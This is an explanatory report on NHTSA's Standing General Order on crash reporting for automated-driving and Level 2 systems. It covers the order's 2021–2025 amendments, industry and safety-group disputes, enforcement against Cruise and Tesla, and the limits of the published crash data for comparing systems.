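# NHTSA's Standing General Order on automated-vehicle crash reporting as a precedent for AI incident reporting

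## What the order requires and how it has changed since 2021

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Since June 2021 it has required named companies to report crashes in which a vehicle was driving itself, or was steering and controlling its speed while a human driver supervised. The requirement is in Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA amended in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

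The order covers two classes of technology, which NHTSA defines using the driving automation scale of SAE, an engineering society. An automated driving system (ADS), at SAE Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions. Robotaxis use one. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay attentive throughout. Many consumers have bought cars with Level 2 systems. In the original text, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA gave separate reasons for watching each class. With an ADS, it was concerned about sensors, the software's decisions and systems that keep changing through updates. With Level 2, it was concerned about the split of responsibility between car and driver, and about drivers who rely on the system too much.

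NHTSA already collected reports of deaths and injuries under its early warning rules, but those reports were little use for tracking crashes involving automation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed with the White House budget office, explains why. Manufacturers sent the reports only once a quarter, and they had to include a death only if a third party had made a claim or alleged a defect. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and a company that merely operated self-driving vehicles did not have to report anything. The reports also did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. NHTSA could therefore learn of a robotaxi crash months late, with no sign that automation had played a part, or not learn of it at all.

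### A duty that binds only the companies served

Section 30166(g) of title 49 of the US Code already let NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", so the agency needed no new law or regulation to issue the order. The same statute, the Safety Act, covers motor vehicle equipment, and NHTSA treats driving software as equipment. This lets it require reports from software developers as well as carmakers. The agency's chief counsel signed the order, and each company's duty to report began once NHTSA served it with a copy.

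The drawback of that speed is that only companies NHTSA has served must report. NHTSA served 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Besides carmakers and robotaxi developers, they included Apple, Verizon, an electric utility in Virginia and a bus agency in Livermore, California. By May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency expects to add about four companies a year. A new company that NHTSA has not yet served does not have to report, and neither do car owners or drivers.

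A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties and a Justice Department lawsuit to compel a response. Under the current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

### The current rules, step by step

A company that hears of an incident on a public road in the United States must determine whether it was a crash, when the company had notice of it, whether the system was engaged, and how serious the outcome was.

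The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. This excludes near misses. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and two other cars collide as a result, the robotaxi counts as involved, and an allegation that it contributed is enough. NHTSA defends this broad definition by saying that it leaves companies few judgment calls.

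Notice means information from any source and in any form, including data sent by the vehicle, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The deadline starts to run even if the company has not verified the information. This matters most for Level 2 cars, whose makers may first hear of a crash from a lawyer's letter. The one exception is a crash that a company knows about only from another company's report under the order, if the company has nothing materially different to add.

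The order counts a system as engaged if it was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the crash's end. A driver's attempt to switch it on in that period also counts, even if the system did not turn on. The first version of the order included the 30-second window, and NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) added the wording about attempts. Without the window, crashes in which the system handed control back a second before impact would be left out of the reports. NHTSA says the window allows for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is driving.

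If all of that is satisfied, the outcome decides the deadline. The company must report within five calendar days, weekends and holidays included, if the crash led to any of the following:

- a death
- the transport of anyone to a hospital for medical treatment
- a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
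- the deployment of an airbag
- the towing of a vehicle, but only if the company's vehicle has an ADS

These triggers apply to everyone in the crash. An airbag that deploys in the other car counts.

Less serious crashes are reportable only for an ADS, and the report is due by the fifteenth of the following month. The crash must cause property damage that the company reasonably expects to exceed $1,000, but any amount of property damage is enough if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. This excludes minor collisions in which someone else ran into the ADS vehicle. It also excludes some crashes with minor injuries, because an injury that does not send anyone to a hospital does not by itself make a crash reportable.

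When companies learn something materially new about a crash in a five-day report, they must update the report by the fifteenth of the next month. This requirement covers nine fields on the form, including whether the system was engaged, the severity of the worst alleged injury and the written narrative. Companies no longer have to update monthly reports.

### The 2021, 2023 and 2025 versions

The first amendment, in August 2021, did not change these rules. NHTSA explained in a footnote to its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) that the only change was to have companies report through a web portal instead of uploading a PDF form. The table therefore treats the two 2021 texts as one.

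| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | June 29, 2021 | April 5, 2023 (in force May 15) | April 24, 2025 (in force June 16) |
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | Involved: 1 day, update on day 10 | Involved: 1 day, update on day 10 | Struck: 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
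| Tow-away, ADS | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, Level 2 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if it meets the damage test |
| Any other Level 2 crash | No report | No report | No report |
| Later updates | Any material new information | Any material new information | Nine fields, five-day reports only |
| Month with nothing to report | Nil report | Nil report | No report |
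| Several companies, one crash | Each reports | Each reports | One report is usually enough |
| Maximum penalty per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

The 2023 amendment relaxed the deadline for crashes that involved only a tow or an airbag deployment. The 2025 amendment went much further. It was one of the first two actions under the Department of Transportation's Automated Vehicle Framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The other expanded an exemption program to include domestically produced vehicles.

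NHTSA eliminated one-day reports. Companies had complained that the deadline forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, and NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It added that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. That is a fair reason to allow more time for reports, though this direct contact is voluntary.

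Removing the tow-away trigger for Level 2 loses more information. A crash that leaves a car unable to drive away can be severe even if no airbag deploys, but since June 2025 NHTSA has no longer received a report of such a crash unless another trigger applies. Any fall in Level 2 reports after that date may therefore reflect the rule change rather than fewer crashes. NHTSA and carmakers disagree about whether the order should cover Level 2 at all.

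In 2025, a change to the definition of "involved" considerably narrowed the reporting trigger for vulnerable road users. Previously, a cyclist or pedestrian was involved if a vehicle struck them, if the crash injured them in some other way, or if someone alleged that they had helped cause the crash by influencing how any of the vehicles drove. Now they are involved only if a vehicle strikes them.

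The order used to require every company on the list to file a report each month, even if only to say that it had nothing to report. These nil reports were tedious, and nearly pointless for a firm with no vehicles on the road. But NHTSA could see when a filing was missing, and a company that filed a false one had made an untrue statement to a federal agency. Now, when a company files nothing, it may have had no crashes that month, or it may not have checked.

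### The same crashes under the 2023 and 2025 rules

Suppose another car runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi whose ADS is engaged. Nobody goes to a hospital, no airbag deploys, both vehicles drive away, and the company expects $900 of damage. The 2023 rules required the company to include this crash in a monthly report, as they did for every ADS crash without a serious trigger. The 2025 rules don't require a report. Both versions would require a monthly report if the company expected $1,500 of damage, or if the robotaxi had hit the other car, even with only $900 of damage.

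The $900 case is less trivial than it sounds, because NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. An obvious example is a robotaxi that stops for no good reason in a moving lane. But the agency says that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to give it anything to act on, and that it still learns of more serious crashes through the injury and airbag triggers.

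Suppose a driver using a Level 2 system hits a guardrail hard enough to bend a wheel. A tow truck removes the car, but no airbag deploys and the driver is unhurt. In 2023 the carmaker had to report this crash within five calendar days. Today it does not have to report it at all, since the monthly report has never applied to Level 2.

If a company learned on a Friday that its robotaxi had struck a cyclist who then rode away, the 2023 rules required a report by Saturday and an updated report ten days after that Friday, even if nothing had changed. The 2025 rules require the report by Wednesday, and an update only if the company learns something new. The two versions differ more when a robotaxi brakes for a cyclist without touching them and a van then hits the robotaxi from behind. Under the 2023 rules, an allegation that the cyclist had helped cause the crash was enough to require a one-day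 report. Under the 2025 rules, if nobody goes to a hospital and no other serious trigger applies, whether the crash must be reported depends on the $1,000 property-damage threshold.

### The order's term, its clearance and the planned rule

The order has an expiry date. It also needs separate clearance from the White House budget office, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent rule. The expiry, the clearance and the replacement follow different timetables and are easy to confuse.

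NHTSA set the order's term at three years in 2021 and restarted it with the 2023 and 2025 versions, so the current version runs until April 2028. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a client alert from the law firm Honigman, gives the expiry date as April 2026, but that was when the 2023 version's term was due to end.

The order needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to get approval before they collect certain information from the public. NHTSA (2021) reported in December that it had requested emergency approval on the day it issued the order, and that OMB had granted it for six months the next day. On March 6, 2023, OMB approved a three-year extension. NHTSA did not begin the next renewal until March 4, 2026, when it asked in a notice titled *Agency Information Collection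 Activities* (2026) to extend a "currently approved" collection. In its May 26 notice, which has the same title, it asked OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" one. The change in wording suggests that the clearance lapsed in between.

The order stays in force during a lapse in OMB approval, and its term is unchanged. But as NHTSA acknowledged in the May notice, nobody has to respond to a federal collection of information that lacks a valid OMB control number. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap could therefore argue that it had no duty to report, and NHTSA would find a penalty harder to defend. Manufacturers must still tell the agency about safety defects, because that duty comes from the Safety Act. NHTSA asked OMB for another three years of approval and allowed 30 days for public comment, so OMB's decision could come no earlier than the summer of 2026.

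The planned rule, listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM63, would write the reporting duty into NHTSA's permanent regulations. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the spring 2025 agenda, it would largely codify the order and might widen what companies must report. Honigman once expected a proposal in November of the year it was writing, but in May 2026 NHTSA still described the rulemaking as planned and would not commit to a date. A rule would remove the expiry date, though NHTSA would still have to renew the OMB clearance. It would also be harder to change, since NHTSA would need a new rulemaking to amend it, whereas it has rewritten the order three times without one.

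## Regulator, carmakers and safety groups on what companies must report

NHTSA received fourteen comments on its March 2026 proposal to extend the order, four of them from one person. Most supported another three years of reporting but also proposed changes. Carmakers wanted to report less, while Consumer Reports wanted more crashes reported and more details disclosed. In its May reply, NHTSA left the order unchanged and deferred some of the arguments to the planned rule.

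### NHTSA: fast reports, checked later

NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. Its staff read individual crash reports and decide which ones to follow up, using the agency's power to demand video, vehicle logs and engineering records. For that purpose, speed matters more than verification. NHTSA rejected some commenters' requests for independent verification because it would add cost and delay reports that the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. It expects companies to update about 9% of their five-day reports for Level 2 systems and 4% of those for ADS. These low rates don't prove that first reports are accurate, since a company sends an update only if it learns something new.

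The agency's best evidence for this approach is its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which opened the case on October 17, 2024, lists reports under the order as the reason for the investigation. It describes four reports in which a Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA listed no consumer complaints about the problem and no reports under its older early warning rules.

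In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, seven of which have report numbers under the order. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine. The case was still active in July, when the agency asked for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

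The order helped NHTSA find a pattern that its other sources had missed, but more than ten months after the pedestrian's death. The crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024. Tesla began developing the update the next day, and NHTSA opened its investigation less than four months after the report.

The reports have played a smaller part in other cases. In October 2025 NHTSA opened *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), an investigation into red-light running and other violations. The agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and 4 media reports. The order may have mattered more in the visibility case because a driver can see that a car has run a red light much more easily than that glare has blinded a camera.

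### Carmakers: drop Level 2, and make a rule

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members include the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objects to continuing the order in its current form. It says it does not oppose data collection in general. Its main demand is to end reporting for Level 2 systems. The group argues that drivers using these systems must stay attentive and in control, and that NHTSA would still have consumer complaints, early warning reports and its recall powers.

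NHTSA answers that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations and that the technology is still changing. The visibility case supports the agency's position, because the complaints and early warning reports that the Alliance is relying on to fill the gap had produced nothing when NHTSA opened its investigation.

The Alliance has a better argument about procedure. It says NHTSA should create such a broad reporting duty through a rulemaking, with public notice and comment, instead of imposing it by order. NHTSA wrote the order for an emerging technology, but it will soon apply to most new cars. By the Alliance's figures, Level 2 features were in just over a quarter of model year 2021 vehicles and about a third of those from 2023. By model year 2025, buyers could get steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control in roughly half of new vehicles. The planned rule would answer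 the Alliance's objection, but the order continues until NHTSA issues it.

The Alliance also wants to cut the engagement window from 30 seconds to 5. It cites UN Regulation 171, under which manufacturers notify authorities of a safety-critical event if the system was on within the previous 5 seconds. NHTSA stood by its reasons for the longer window and said a change could make it harder to compare trends with earlier years. It will reconsider the length when it writes the rule. The agency's July 2026 request to Tesla asked about crashes using a 15-second window, so its investigators do not always need 30 seconds. But they can narrow a broad set of reports later, and they cannot recover data on crashes that nobody had to report.

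On smaller points, the Alliance asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, and for an end to reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA said companies can file early to avoid filing on a weekend, and left its rule on damage unchanged. The Alliance would accept a national data repository for ADS vehicles if it came with a ban on separate state and local reporting. NHTSA also wants to replace the differing state rules, but for now it only encourages states to align theirs with the order.

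### The cost of reporting and the cost of screening

NHTSA estimates that the order will produce 9,574 reports a year and take companies 19,208 hours.

| Type of report | Reports per year | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, update | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, update | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Setting up accounts | – | 2 |
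| Total | 9,574 | 19,208 |

The estimate allows two hours per report, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. At an average of $126.29 an hour, the total is about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects to cover. The previous estimate was 31,319 hours.

The Alliance replies that NHTSA is counting the wrong thing, because a carmaker must review every crash it hears about to find the few it has to report. Early information is often ambiguous, so staff have to keep checking whether a crash has become reportable. From 2018 to 2022, companies sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early warning rules, and the order defines notice more broadly than those rules do.

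Ford's experience supports this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, described Ford's screening in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford considers only about 8–14% of the incidents it receives potentially relevant to the order, and must investigate those further. It filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025.

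NHTSA stood by its estimate, saying that the figures are averages and that many reports are straightforward. That reply does not address screening, which the Alliance correctly says the estimate leaves out. But the Alliance gave no figure of its own for hours or dollars. If companies spent an hour on each of 18,000 notices, at NHTSA's hourly rate, the total would roughly double to $4.7 million, or about 30 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles sold in model year 2025. The true cost could be several times higher and still be small for the industry as a whole, though it would fall unevenly on companies.

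### Safety groups: keep the order and close its gaps

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, has had to defend the order's existence while also criticizing its contents. In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended eliminating the program. When NHTSA kept a reduced version in April 2025, the group wrote in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes and that the changes did nothing to address the underreporting.

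In the 2026 round, Consumer Reports (2026) supported a three-year extension. It cited its January survey of 2,228 US adults, in which 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other safety incidents involving their self-driving vehicles. It also asked NHTSA to fix the rule on notice and to limit what companies can withhold.

NHTSA lists the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, among the commenters that raised issues with the reporting requirements and the published data. A 2024 IIHS study that the NTSB cites compared Nissan and BMW vehicles that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 vehicles did not have lower crash rates. If these systems are a convenience and don't make driving safer, there is less reason to exempt them from crash reporting.

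NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses, citing the burden. Some commenters wanted a database better suited to research. NHTSA replied that research was not the order's main purpose, but that it would consider better ways to present the data.

### Crashes that the company never hears about

A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit airbag deployments will learn of many crashes within minutes and must report those that qualify. A carmaker that collects no such data may hear of a crash only from a driver, a lawyer or a journalist, if at all. It can file far fewer reports and still comply fully, and it attracts less attention from regulators and the press. The rule therefore gives companies a reason not to collect crash data.

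The NTSB found this problem when it investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using the system hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second car. The drivers of those two cars died.

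Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford then reported both to NHTSA, as the order required.

Ford's telematics systems, which transmit information from its vehicles, collected data on BlueCruise use, but Ford had not designed them to detect reportable crashes, and they did not transmit airbag deployments. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was active.

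The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the industry's total, and listed telematics as its source for 83% of them. No other carmaker filed more than 99, and nine filed fewer than ten. Yet among other carmakers that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet, more than half of model year 2023 vehicles could use Level 2 features. The NTSB accepted that differences between the systems may explain some of the gap, but considered it too large for that to be the only cause. It concluded that the database probably does not capture the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

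Consumer Reports wants to require any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify and report their crashes. The NTSB would go further and require new Level 2 vehicles to have a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from any source. That does not answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source for nearly two weeks after the San Antonio crash.

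Better telematics would still miss some crashes. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office argued that Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's telematics, so some of the worst crashes could be missing from its reports. Tesla also told investigators in the visibility case that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to underreporting.

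### What companies can keep out of the published reports

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and anything that a company claims is confidential business information. A company can make that claim for only three fields:

- the version of the automation feature
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work
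- the written narrative of the crash

Outsiders would most want to read these fields. Without them, the public can learn that a Level 2 system was engaged in a fatal crash, but may not learn which software was running, whether the car was where the system was meant to operate, or what happened in the seconds before impact.

Tesla's recent reports show the effect of redaction. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons, so readers cannot tell from the reports whether the system stopped the car, the driver did, or something else happened first. A month later, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, covered a fatal crash in New Jersey that Tesla also reported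 with redactions. Autopilot is Tesla's more basic Level 2 system, and the "Autopilot/FSD" in the headline does not specify which system was in use. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same problem in November.

Even redacted reports can be useful. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had not previously connected those four with Autopilot or FSD.

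Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it has limited the fields companies can claim as confidential. It has also promised to keep reviewing whether it can release more. The agency receives the full reports, so it can still find defects, but redaction prevents researchers, state officials and crash victims' families from checking its judgment when it decides not to investigate.

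### Enforcement against Cruise and Tesla

The most serious known case of a misleading report involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the person about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the order.

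Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for improving its compliance under a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. A false report can therefore bring criminal as well as civil consequences. But Cruise's omission was unusually easy to prove because the crash was public and the robotaxi's cameras had recorded it.

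NHTSA opened its Tesla inquiry on August 19, 2025, after finding that the company had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), its September letter to Tesla, listed 123 potentially late reports. One was among the four that had prompted the visibility investigation. A long gap between crash and report does not in itself break the rules, because the deadline runs from when a company has notice of the crash. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash.

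The agency also said it had received allegations of crashes that consumers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla may not have passed on. It asked for a list of all such reportable crashes. In a revised letter in October, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data does not corroborate, and why it had not reported a particular crash that killed four people. Tesla's reply was due on November 21, 2025. The inquiry appears to be still open as of December 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a penalty.

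In both cases NHTSA had a report to check. It could compare Cruise's account with other evidence of the crash, and it could see from the dates of Tesla's reports that they were late. Crashes that companies never report are harder to detect. NHTSA looks for them in police reports, news stories and complaints, but these often don't show whether a driving system was engaged. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB and local police needed Ford's help to establish whether the system was engaged.

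## Whether the published data can compare one system with another

NHTSA first published the reports in June 2022. Each entry names the company and the vehicle model, so anyone can count crashes by company. That count depends on how far a company's vehicles drive and how much the company learns about their crashes, as well as on how safe its system is. Tesla has by far the most reported crashes among makers of Level 2 systems. Waymo has the most among companies with an ADS, but it also drives more automated miles than any other US company.

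### Three files and a break in June 2025

NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, offers three files: one for crashes in which an ADS was engaged, one for Level 2 systems, and one labeled "Other" for reports in which the company did not identify the type of system engaged. NHTSA gives the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

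The current files start on June 16, 2025, when the third amendment took effect. Older reports are in an archive and use different data fields. NHTSA also used to sort crashes in its charts by the system the vehicle was equipped with, but now sorts them by the system that was engaged. Some companies had labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, and the agency is still working with them on corrections. A company's total can therefore change without any new crashes.

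Each row in the files is a report, and one crash can produce several. An update keeps the original report's number but gets a new version number. Two companies may also report the same crash. Under the older rules, General Motors duplicated Cruise's reports, and Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, duplicated Waymo's. NHTSA adds an incident number to link such reports, but warns that it can be missing or wrong if the company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cleaned the ADS data for July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Counting rows would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

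### The dispute over mileage

NHTSA tells users that it has not adjusted the counts for fleet size or distance driven, and that they should not assume the reports are statistically representative. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA wrote that the order is not designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden. The agency can ask a company for mileage once it opens an investigation.

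Researchers still compare systems by taking mileage from other sources. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, combined crash reports with the miles that Waymo and Cruise had reported to a California regulator. They found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo in San Francisco, based on about one million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

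IIHS wants NHTSA to collect mileage data itself. It argues that the country's patchwork of data makes accurate comparison difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues propose that companies report miles by month and location, with driverless miles separated from supervised ones.

NHTSA's position makes sense for finding defects. Four crashes in glare and dust were enough to open the Tesla visibility investigation, however many miles Tesla's customers had driven. NHTSA's argument about burden is stronger for Level 2 systems than for robotaxis. Robotaxi operators know how far their vehicles travel, but a carmaker that receives no data from its cars cannot know how far customers drove with the system on.

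### How much the answer depends on the miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so an error in the miles changes the rate as much as an error in the count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, June 2026) shows the size of the problem. It uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026.

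Waymo publishes cumulative mileage, including 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Jang interpolated between such milestones and estimated 116 million miles for the period, or 5.6 crashes per million. The paper's appendix gives a range of 4.8 to 6.3, depending on whether the true mileage was 130 or 100 million, but dividing the 648 crashes by those mileages gives 5.0 to 6.5. Uncertainty about mileage alone makes the top of the range about 30% higher than the bottom.

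Rates for individual cities are even less reliable. Jang allocated miles to each city by its share of Waymo's lifetime mileage, which gave Austin 10.2 crashes per million miles, Los Angeles 7.2 and San Francisco 7.0. But Waymo had barely started in Austin by the end of 2024, so Austin's share of recent miles must be higher than its lifetime share. Using each city's share of Waymo's 2025 driving instead lowers Austin's rate to about 7.6 and Los Angeles's to 5.9, which is below San Francisco's.

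Almost no mileage data are available for Level 2 systems. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, points out that researchers cannot calculate or compare crash rates from NHTSA's data without mileage, and that Tesla's own safety reports were the only national source of Level 2 crash rates. Those reports have problems too. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures and merged two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and one without. The combined rate should fall between the two original rates, but in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both, probably because Tesla had also reclassified some crashes. In another quarter, the new figure implied that Teslas had driven 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them, although automatic emergency braking turns on automatically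 at the start of every drive.

### What the mix of crashes can show without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that ADS and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. The data on human drivers come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to police. For ADS crashes, Jang used both the archived and the current files and had to discard about a third of the filings.

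| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| All ADS filings | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| ADS verified as engaged | 3,253 |
| Public roads only, without parking lots | 3,031 |
| One entry per incident | 2,668 |
| Further exclusions based on the narratives | 2,450 |

Only 828 of the 2,450 incidents date from 2021 to 2024, the years with data on human drivers. Jang had a large language model read each narrative and assign a crash type. The work revealed several pitfalls in comparing companies with each other or ADS vehicles with human drivers.

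Waymo and Cruise recorded driverless operation differently. For the driver or operator type on the form, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise used an option for a remote operator. Filtering for "None" gives 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding remote operators raises the total to 576 and includes Cruise, but it may also include incidents in which a remote operator was steering, which is arguably human driving.

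Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. This is odd because the automated vehicle is usually the one that gets hit, often while standing still. Jang attributes the difference to robotaxi companies collecting any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, crashes while backing up appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious ADS crashes as of serious human ones, but no backing crashes remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

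Injury rates are hard to compare because robotaxis are often empty. Nobody was inside the vehicle in 52% of the driverless crashes. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure for driverless vehicles with passengers was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Limiting the comparison to vehicles with passengers is an imperfect adjustment, since trips with passengers may differ in route and speed from trips without them.

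The narratives also leave out facts that companies enter elsewhere on the same form. The model classified each crash by whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. It wrongly excluded 18% of crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the narratives never mentioned the airbag. It made the same error with 7.5% of injury crashes. How companies describe events also affected the model's output. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven.

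Two differences held in all twelve versions of the analysis, which varied the severity threshold, the weighting of human crashes and the definition of driverless. When remote operators were included, the share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn across oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

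The single-vehicle result is more secure than the result for turning crashes. Jang could check it against other fields on the form, and the model's mistakes had made the difference look smaller than it was. No such check exists for turning crashes. In most versions of the analysis, turning crashes were less common among ADS vehicles than among human drivers, even at an upper limit that did not rely on the model. This no longer held at the upper limit after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive.

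Neither result is a crash rate. If other drivers ran into robotaxis more often, single-vehicle crashes would make up a smaller share of the total even if their number stayed the same. Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results describe Waymo far more than the industry.

### What Waymo's mileage adds

Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate crash rates. Its own researchers did so for 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They sorted crashes into eleven types and built human benchmarks from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Compared with those benchmarks, Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and it also had significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries. Both results fit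 Jang's findings on the mix of crashes.

Human drivers do not report many of their minor crashes to police, whereas Waymo had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. To account for this, Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total and also looked at severe outcomes, such as airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. Teoh and colleagues note that the estimate has a drawback, because it assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report.

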